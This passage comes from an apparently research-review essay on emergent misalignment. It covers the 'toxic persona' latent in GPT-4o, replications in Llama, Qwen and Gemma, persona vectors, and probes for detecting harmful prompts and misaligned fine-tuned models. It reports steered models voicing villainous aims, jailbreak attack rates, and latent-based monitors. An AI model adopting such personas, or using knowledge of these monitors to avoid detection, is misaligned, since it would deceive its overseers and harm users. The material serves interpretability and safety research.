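| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The intended effects of steering largely survived, so the trait need not involve damage to refusal. Two of the models became safer than they were without steering, which is possible because the training objective rewards extra refusals. The same method could be tried on the decoder vector of #10. If the steered model still talked like a villain once its refusals were back to normal, then villainous speech and damage to refusal would be separable in GPT-4o as well.

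### Steering during training

Refusal can also change when developers use persona vectors as a safeguard. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the model's weights less towards it. Earlier work recommended the method because it preserves scores on MMLU, an exam-style test.

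Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited this method. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encourages either hallucination or sycophancy, at a range of steering strengths. For hallucination, the largest effect was on refusal:

| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
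|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination score cannot exceed 100, so it fell by at most 22.7 points in Qwen2.5 7B, while successful attacks fell by 67.9 points. The specificity ratio is therefore at most about 0.33 for this model, and at most 0.14 and 0.35 for the other two. The drop in successful attacks is a welcome side effect, but it is much larger than the intended effect.

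The result may depend on the fine-tuning data. Without steering, attacks succeeded on Llama 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data but only 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data itself seems to have weakened refusal, and preventative steering may mostly have blocked that effect. If so, the result reflects how the vector interacts with this dataset more than any close link between hallucination and refusal. Tang and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

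The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. How a persona vector affects refusal seems to depend on the trait, the model and the test, so there is little reason to assume that any particular vector leaves refusal unchanged.

### Misalignment without refusal training

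The best evidence that emergent misalignment is separate from refusal is that training on bad advice also made the version of GPT-4o without safety training broadly misaligned. This "helpful-only" version had no refusal training to lose, because OpenAI had removed safety-related questions and refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every request.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, however, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Safety training may therefore offer some protection in this setting, although losing it does not cause the misalignment.

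These experiments concern fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues do not report steering the helpful-only model with #10. That test would be useful because if #10 worked mainly by suppressing refusal, it should have much less effect on a model that rarely refuses.

### What an incoherence cap controls for

One off-target effect of steering is incoherence. Wang and colleagues capped incoherent answers at 10%, so a high score cannot come from a model producing mostly gibberish. They also used the cap to set each latent's strength, which makes comparisons between latents fairer than a single fixed strength would, because some directions disrupt the model at much lower strengths than others. In Yap's experiment, for example, an autonomy push of length 53 stopped all tool use, while a tool-use push of length 72 at the neighbouring layer left most runs working.

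The cap does not detect side effects that leave the text fluent. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, attack success fell by as much as 85 points while coherence stayed flat or rose slightly and MMLU scores hardly changed. The agent steered with Yap's tool-use vector also passed a basic check that it was still functioning, because only 26% of its runs had no tool calls, fewer than without steering. But it made more than three times as many calls as usual, nearly all of them web searches.

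Changes in refusal are especially easy to miss in the GPT-4o experiments. Wang and colleagues discard refusals and sample new answers, so two latents could have the same misalignment score even if one made the model refuse half of all requests and the other none. The rule for choosing the steering strength may also make side effects larger, because it sets the strength for every latent as high as the cap allows. Weaker steering might produce a little less misalignment with far fewer side effects.

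A better control would steer GPT-4o with random vectors, each at the strength that makes 10% of answers incoherent, and score the answers on the same behaviours as for #10. If #10 caused more misalignment than these vectors, incoherence alone could not explain the difference. Reporting refusals, factual accuracy and performance on ordinary tasks at several strengths would show how much else changes when steering makes GPT-4o sound like a villain.

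## Whether the finding holds in other models

Wang and colleagues found latent #10, the toxic persona latent, in GPT-4o alone. A study of one model cannot show whether a result is general or comes from a peculiarity of that model's training. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders cannot look for #10 and can only check the behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code again, and misalignment rose on all six of their tests, including by 23 percentage points on a deception test. To check the internal finding, researchers have to run similar searches in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

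### An evil persona in Llama and a fictional villain in Qwen

Arditi and Chen's *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a search for such features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work, so the two teams seem to have arrived at the idea separately.

They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They kept the 200 of 131,072 latents whose decoder vectors were most closely aligned with the average shift in activations. They then steered with each latent while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet. The latents with large effects were concentrated around layers 7–11 of Llama's 32 and layers 11–15 of Qwen's 28. As they point out, the test is crude because a latent that merely made the model more likely to pick the letter A would also change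 the score.

From the 200, they picked ten latents per model that they judged relevant to misalignment. One in Llama, which they call an "evil persona" feature, is most active on versions of the DAN jailbreak that include an instruction to be evil. When a user offered to fulfil one wish, the steered model's reply was a wish for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. One in Qwen, the "fictional villain" feature, is active on passages about characters such as Sauron from *The Lord of the Rings*. "Fictional villain" is more clearly a label for a character than "toxic persona" is, but the only published evidence for the feature is the texts that activate it. The steered Qwen answers in the post come from steering a different latent, one for cruelty.

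Some of the ten latents are not sinister. For example, steering with a "nonsense" latent made Llama advise a user who wanted quick money to fold a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice cream parlour.

Arditi and Chen then removed all ten latents at once, at a single layer of each misaligned model. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly and the models stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. Wang and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, so this experiment adds a test of the latents as a group. The post doesn't mention removing ten random latents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop would come from removing any ten latents.

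Fine-tuning strengthens largely the same latents from one run to the next. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared in all three runs, including all ten that they had picked. In Qwen, 158 did, including five of their ten. Three random selections of 200 latents would almost never share even one. But the runs used the same dataset and the same dictionary, so the overlap doesn't show whether a second dictionary would contain these latents.

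They were puzzled that many of the latents also rose after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though less than after bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and that any further training slightly weakens that suppression. In the comments, one of the researchers who first reported emergent misalignment offered a similar idea, that narrow fine-tuning makes a model worse in general, including at identifying what an assistant is supposed to do. On either account, bad data causes only part of the rise in a "villain" latent.

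### Four models and their strongest latents

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, avoid this problem by comparing each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. Changes that both kinds of training cause then cancel out. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and all of them became misaligned. They then steered the well-behaved copies with selected latents, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less:

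| Model | Strongest latent | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column gives the highest rate among each model's three misaligned copies. The paper's summary gives lower rates for fine-tuned Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), so Llama's best latent appears to outdo fine-tuning. The Llama figure would be correct if the 10% limit on incoherence also applied to the fine-tuned copies, but applying that limit doesn't give the Qwen figure. A single latent clearly outdid fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

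Gemma 3's result is the closest to GPT-4o's. Its strongest latent activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or evil character, and the steered model describes itself as a harmful assistant. The next strongest latent reached only 12.5%. For Gemma 2, the detailed results include a latent for grand, villainous declarations. This latent reached 35.9%, slightly more than the latent in the summary.

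Latents for villains or jailbreak characters can cause misalignment in all four models, but they are the strongest in only some of them. In Llama, the latent that Arditi and Chen call an evil persona reached just 7.1%, the lowest of the four latents that worked. In Qwen, the top latent concerns the idea that the ends justify the means, and it scored higher than a latent for role-play personas by about one answer in 240.

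The Llama and Qwen results are only a partly independent replication, because Vetter and colleagues used dictionaries that Arditi and Chen had trained. Three of their four Llama latents and one of their five Qwen latents also appear on Arditi and Chen's lists. The same latents can therefore appear when the fine-tuning data and ranking method differ, but any quirk of the dictionaries would affect both studies. The Gemma results are a more independent test, because those dictionaries come from Google DeepMind.

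All the latents that induced misalignment came from one middle layer per model: layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 28 in Qwen, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 and 31 of 62 in Gemma 3. The researchers tried one or two other layers in each model and found much weaker effects, though they lacked the resources for a systematic search. These results suggest that OpenAI's choice of GPT-4o's middle layer was sensible.

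A latent's rise after fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it steered. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by rise in all three fields and reached 10.4% when steered. The latent for villainous declarations ranked between 74th and 330th but reached more than three times that percentage. If GPT-4o is similar, latents that steer more strongly than #10 may well lie outside the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues tested.

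### Latents that cause misalignment but do not cure it

Vetter and colleagues also steered the misaligned copies away from each latent. If a latent's power to induce misalignment showed that it was the cause, the strongest inducers should also be the best remedies. They often were not:

| Model and latent | Induced in the well-behaved model | Left after bad medical advice | Left after bad legal advice | Left after bad security advice |
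|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no steering | – | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| AI colonization briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no steering | – | 25.4% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

The AI colonization latent, which activates on science-fiction scenarios about AI and space, was the weakest of Gemma 3's nine inducers. Yet steering against it removed about as much misalignment as steering against the jailbreak persona latent, and much more in the legal copy. In Qwen, steering against the strongest inducer barely reduced the legal copy's misalignment. The researchers suggest that steering reduces misalignment most when the latent's mechanism matches the one that caused it in that particular model, which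 would mean that different bad datasets work through partly different mechanisms. Steering GPT-4o's misaligned copies against #10 had similarly uneven results.

Another GPT-4o finding replicates well in Llama. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a latent for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's "assistant persona" latent had a similar effect in GPT-4o.

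### Villain texts that do not make a villain

If a model learns villainous personas from pre-training text, training it on more text about villains might have the same effect as training it on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues tested this using a million web documents from a public collection as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 misalignment latents. The top documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

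For 21 of the 23 latents, fine-tuning on the latent's top 1,000 documents made it more active, and eight rose enough to rank among the 200 largest increases. But the models did not become coherently misaligned, and their answers often just resembled web pages.

For three of the latents, the researchers then turned documents into pairs of questions and answers, keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Training Gemma 2 on pairs that came from documents for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent also produced misalignment, at a rate of 10.8%.

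A more active latent is evidently not enough to make a model misbehave, at least when the rise is of this size. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. On this view, training on a novel that quotes a villain would not link the villain's character to the assistant. Other possible explanations are that models learn more easily from text written by other models, or that the incoherence hid any change of character.

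Pairs inspired by random documents produced less misalignment, 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same settings. The content of the villain documents therefore seems to matter, but the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the latents. The researchers had also filtered the villain documents using language models' misalignment scores, and they do not describe a similar filter for the random ones.

### Evidence that needs no dictionary

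Feature splitting and doubtful labels are problems of SAEs, so a method without an SAE is a useful cross-check. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies to 53 traits. Each vector comes from comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with those when it avoids the trait, as do the personality vectors of Feng and colleagues. According to Li and colleagues, Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors, and they use this to explain emergent misalignment. The result agrees with the SAE studies, but the method finds only traits that someone thought to ask about, while an SAE search can also find a persona nobody was looking for, such as a villain. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen also worked on both lines of research, so the teams are not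 separate.

Zeng and colleagues' method worked for "evil" in Qwen3-8B but failed in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because that model refused to write any evil answers, so there was nothing to compare. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b still worked in the original model. Failing to find a persona direction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks one, especially if the model has had strong safety training.

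Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared misaligned copies of one starting model. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team took a misalignment direction from each copy's activations and found that copies trained on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo's team calls this a convergent representation, but copies of the same model already share most of their internal structure.

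Even within one model, the convergence depends on the format of the data. In Qwen2.5 32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.80 between the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes when both were written as ordinary chat. When they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, its direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. The direction from the tastes rewritten as code had a similarity of −0.12 to the medical direction. Changing a dataset's format also cut misalignment by about half on average. If the direction represented a single villainous persona, it should not depend so heavily on whether the bad advice was written as prose or as code.

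Nadaf, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a candidate persona before any bad fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated fields, keeping four directions for each. The subspaces formed by each field's directions overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones, and about 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for style.

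Adding this subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which may be why it stayed aligned. The evidence from adding the subspace does not have this weakness. Still, the contrast between reckless and careful speakers could capture recklessness as a general trait rather than a particular character.

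The best evidence that a persona direction recurs in models from different developers is for the assistant persona rather than the villain persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They averaged each role's activations and looked for the main axes along which the roles differ. In all three models, the largest axis runs from fantastical characters to roles similar to the ordinary assistant. The roles' positions on this axis correlate at more than 0.92 between every pair of models.

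Agreement falls off quickly after the first axis. The second axis correlates at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's is almost unrelated to theirs. Qwen's third axis, which runs from caregivers and healers to hackers and saboteurs, is the closest to a villain axis, and it matches poorly with the other models' axes.

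Steering towards the assistant made all three models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona. But moving away from the assistant is not the same as becoming evil. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. The assistant axis is thus a plausible counterpart to OpenAI's "assistant persona" latent, but these results don't show whether latent #10 has a counterpart too.

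### What counts as the same feature

Vetter and colleagues call Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent similar to the toxic persona. They base this on the latent's label and the answers the model gives when steered with it, because the two decoder vectors can't be compared directly. The two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, and their coordinates are unrelated even when the dimensions match.

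Researchers can instead compare what activates two latents. *Towards Universality* (2024) does this for Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model has dictionaries of 24,576 latents. For every Pythia latent, the study finds the Mamba latent whose activity correlates with it best across a million tokens. With so many candidates, even a latent without a true counterpart will have some best match, so the correlation needs a baseline.

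But latents that are active on the same texts can have different effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work this out for two dictionaries of one model. They prove that similarity of decoder vectors and similarity of activity are independent: two latents can write in exactly the same direction and never be active together, or always be active together and write in perpendicular directions. They also define causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when an experimenter removes each latent's contribution. If the later layers acted as a fixed linear map J, it would be

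causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder vectors and co-activation runs from 0 to 1. With a co-activation of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5, the causal similarity is only 0.45. Real layers are not linear, so this is an approximation, but it explains why a shared label is weak evidence of a shared role.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found the same gap in practice between a latent's meaning and its effect. They trained one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the latents are shared, so latent 500 is the same latent in all four. Descriptions carried over well between models. Scores for how well they fit what activates a latent correlated at about 0.9, but scores for what the latents do correlated at only about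 0.5. Some of the agreement comes from the training itself, which rewards latents that can reconstruct all four models' activations at once.

A shared dictionary for Llama, Qwen and Gemma would allow a much better test of the persona claim. Researchers could fine-tune all three on the same bad advice and see whether the same latent becomes more active in each and steers each towards misalignment. Only OpenAI could add GPT-4o, but it could instead publish the activity of latent #10 on a fixed set of public texts, so that anyone could look for the latents in open models that match it best.

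Studies testing whether the finding holds in other models would need to compare effects in more detail than a single misalignment score allows. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separately scored eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate often had very different mixes of misbehaviour. Two latents that both raise misalignment to 35% may likewise produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

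### From small models to the frontier

The SAE replications cover models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. The misalignment itself also varies with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two random seeds. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size they put at about 200 billion, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. With medical data, it was 0.90.

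The replications show that small models can become misaligned, but they seem to need training data closer to the harmful behaviour, such as bad advice. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the control experiment that first suggested a persona did not reproduce its original result. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for copies trained on the same code with an educational purpose. If the apparent intent behind the code does not affect small models, they may be a poor guide to how large models represent the kind of assistant that would write it.

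The finding could hold more or less strongly in larger models. They may represent characters more distinctly, which would fit the unusually dominant latent in Gemma 3, the largest of Vetter and colleagues' four models, but one model doesn't establish a trend. Longer training on reasoning and agentic tasks might also change how firmly a model holds to its assistant role. Lu and colleagues found much the same assistant axis at 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters, so I expect the axis to carry over better than any particular villain latent.

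Outsiders can already test this in models much closer to GPT-4o's size, because the weights of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are public. They could use persona vectors, which don't require an SAE that would be expensive to train for models this large. DeepSeek-V3.1 would be especially informative because, in one run, it had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any emergent misalignment. If activation along a villain direction rose between that point and the first misaligned answers, it would be a plausible cause. If it had already risen fully while the model still showed no misalignment, something else would have to explain why misalignment appeared later.

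## What the 2025 negative results on practical tasks imply

OpenAI mainly proposes using latent #10, the toxic persona latent, in an early-warning system for models that are becoming misaligned. The alternatives include tools that need less compute. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with such tools on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did worse. These comparisons used other models and other latents, so they are evidence about latent #10 only by analogy, and they are more relevant to some of its uses than to others.

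### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They argued that SAEs, if they are a real advance, should already be useful for tasks that matter to people outside interpretability.

The usual tool for this task is a linear probe, which gives each activation x the score

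s = w · x + b

and learns the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples. It uses every dimension of the activation. Smith and colleagues compared it with sparse probes, which use only one latent or a small number of latents. They expected sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

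The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts, some of which included jailbreaks. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks added, including one called "evil confidant". To make the task harder, the study also put harmful text into harmless tasks, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts:

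| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the SAE's reconstruction as input | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after further SAE training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes with a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents did very well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. This supports the suspicion that a dictionary trained on web text, like the one for GPT-4o, misses some of what matters in conversations.

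The second row of the table concerns reconstruction error. A linear probe given only the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. If that is a loss of AUROC, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of random pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the original activations. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent, and tests on familiar data barely revealed the loss.

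SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with an SAE.

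### One comparison across 113 datasets

Harmful intent might simply be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

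Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods that work directly on the activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

If researchers try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test data, luck will inflate the result, as it probably did for latent #10. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by starting with a set of methods, which they call a "quiver". For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured only that one on the test data. SAE probes are useful if adding them to the quiver raises the test score.

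With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage:

- as few as two training examples
- only 5% of examples in one of the classes
- random errors in up to half of the training labels

SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Wrong labels make the validation data unreliable too, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They also changed the test texts of eight datasets, for example by switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression to these changed texts.

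Smith and colleagues mention two related studies. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The other, on biology-related misuse, found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of measure to identify persona jailbreaks with latent #10. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using this measure do not consistently beat attention-based probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

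### Steering with the right latents

The third negative result comes from AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that compares methods for steering a model towards a given concept as well as for detecting that concept in text. Simple baselines did better than SAEs at both.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that steering with SAE latents has had mixed results. They also cite Arad and colleagues (2025), whose results suggest that SAEs may be competitive with supervised methods if researchers choose the latents better. This is plausible, because what activates a latent can differ from what it does to the output, as with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' latent for business competition.

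Latent #10 does not have this weakness, since Wang and colleagues chose it for its effect on the output. Results like those from AxBench are therefore a weak objection to the claim that this latent can cause misalignment, but they raise the question of whether anyone needed an SAE to find such a direction.

Work by Soligo and colleagues suggests that a direction controlling misalignment can be found without an SAE's dictionary. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo's team subtracted the average activation during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. But the method needs examples of misaligned answers, and it gives a single unlabeled direction, whereas the SAE gave separate latents for toxic speech and several kinds of sarcasm.

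### Is the problem SAEs or interpretability?

Smith and colleagues responded to their results by giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They emphasize that this experiment alone would not have been enough to justify that decision, which they also based on other negative results, known defects such as feature absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. They still consider SAEs useful tools but think the field has probably invested too much in them.

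Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, objected in a discussion on the Alignment Forum. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. He argues that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, in his view, that is a limit of interpretability in general, and there was little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting.

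For example, suppose a perfect dictionary has separate latents for 40 equally common kinds of harmful request, such as fraud, poisoning and stalking. A probe limited to 20 latents can recognize at most half of the harmful prompts, while a linear probe can combine all 40 directions in one set of weights.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so failing at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

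Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes but does not apply to the test on reconstructions. The probe in that test was not limited to a few latents, and a perfect SAE would have reproduced the activations exactly, so the drop of 0.048 must come from the SAE itself.

Marks would consider it a fairer test of interpretability if people chose which latents a probe may use based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks where SAE probes generalized badly. They had one language model label the top eight latents for each task and another rank the labels by relevance. On two of the tasks, a probe using only the latent ranked most relevant had a higher AUC on the changed texts than a probe using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052. The labels evidently helped exclude misleading latents on those tasks, but the method did not work on the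 third.

Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where nobody has data that isolates the problem. For example, if researchers know that a classifier relies on a person's gender as a shortcut, they can remove the latents for gender even without labelled data that separates gender from everything else. He admits that a cruder method, deleting gendered words from the text, also did well on the task he had used to demonstrate this.

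Supervised methods should do well on emergent misalignment, because misaligned answers are easy to produce and a language model can grade them.

### Discovering something to test

Classifying prompts and steering towards a chosen concept both start from a known concept. Peng and colleagues (2025) recommend a different use in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks likewise thinks that most interesting uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses. A colleague of his compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people make partial sense of data but don't reveal its "true" units.

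Wang and colleagues call their study a "positive update" on the usefulness of SAEs, and the main reason they give is that the SAE helped them make discoveries. It immediately gave them hypotheses to test by steering, and much the same latents turned up in different experiments. Probably no one would have listed sarcasm in fiction beforehand as a likely cause of misalignment.

A tool for generating hypotheses can also be useful even if it is wrong quite often, as long as experiments then test the hypotheses. Of the 1,000 latents that Wang and colleagues steered with, 990 did not make the final list, and testing those took little except computing time. The negative results on classification are therefore weak evidence against using SAEs to generate hypotheses.

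But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, though they don't give details of the comparison. They also concede that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

In a harder exercise, which Wang and colleagues cite, several teams had to find an unknown problem in a model. Some used SAEs to find it and trace it to the training data. Marks has since concluded that semantic search, which looks for training texts by meaning, is a good baseline for that exercise. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets without an SAE by reading the texts that score highest on an ordinary linear probe.

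OpenAI could apply the same method to GPT-4o by taking the average shift in activations after bad fine-tuning, finding the web texts whose activations lie furthest along that direction, and reading them. If the texts were full of cruel and sarcastic speakers, researchers could have formed the persona hypothesis without an SAE. If they had nothing obvious in common, the SAE would have helped by separating the villain persona from everything else that had changed.

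### Latent #10 as a detector

The negative results apply more directly to the early-warning proposal, because a warning system has to classify models as good or bad.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the average activity of latent #10 had risen on the 44 evaluation prompts in each fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. This rise perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones across the kinds of advice and code they examined. Even the average over a single prompt classified a copy accurately, although unrelated instructions worked less well than the evaluation prompts.

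The 2025 paper gives no figures for a linear probe or a plain mean difference on this task, so we don't know whether latent #10 is a better detector than a direction calculated without an SAE.

A latent can also separate a small number of models perfectly by chance. Suppose there are nine misaligned and nine aligned copies. If a latent's activity is unrelated to misalignment, the probability that the nine misaligned copies have the nine highest values is 1 in 48,620. In a dictionary of 2.1 million such latents, about 43 would separate the copies perfectly. Latent #10 is unlikely to be one of these, because Wang and colleagues chose it for its steering effect and it also rose in copies trained on mixtures of good and bad data. But its perfect separation of the copies cannot show that it is an unusually good detector.

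A mean-difference baseline would be easy to add. Let ā(m) be the average activation of copy m over the evaluation prompts and ā(0) that of the original model. The researchers would take some copies with known behaviour and calculate

w = average ā of the misaligned copies − average ā of the aligned copies

They would then score every new copy by

score(m) = w · [ā(m) − ā(0)]

To make the test fair, they could calculate w from copies trained on health and car advice, then apply it to copies trained on legal advice and code. The results from DeepMind suggest that this baseline would be strong. Latent #10 might still outperform it. In the Olmo model that Li and colleagues studied, the misalignment directions from insecure code and bad medical advice were almost perpendicular. If GPT-4o is similar, a direction calculated from advice alone could miss misalignment from code, whereas latent #10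 rises in both cases.

### Five per cent bad data

The most promising result for an early-warning system comes from training on mixtures of good and bad data. Latent #10 became clearly more active when 5% of the training data were bad (about 300 of 6,000 examples), while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that monitoring such latents can reveal a problem before ordinary behavioural tests do. How well this works depends on the choice of latent, since the satire latents were less effective.

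The comparison somewhat understates how sensitive behavioural tests can be. The misalignment score has a cutoff, so it can stay at zero while answers get slightly worse, whereas a latent's activity can register a small change. A more sensitive behavioural measure would be the average grade, or the probability the model gives to a fixed set of malicious answers. If that probability also rose at 5%, the latent would not give an earlier warning than the behavioural test.

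Narrower tests may also give an earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above normal before any of their other behavioural measures did. A developer who tested the model on the kind of task it had just learned would therefore notice a change before broad misalignment appeared.

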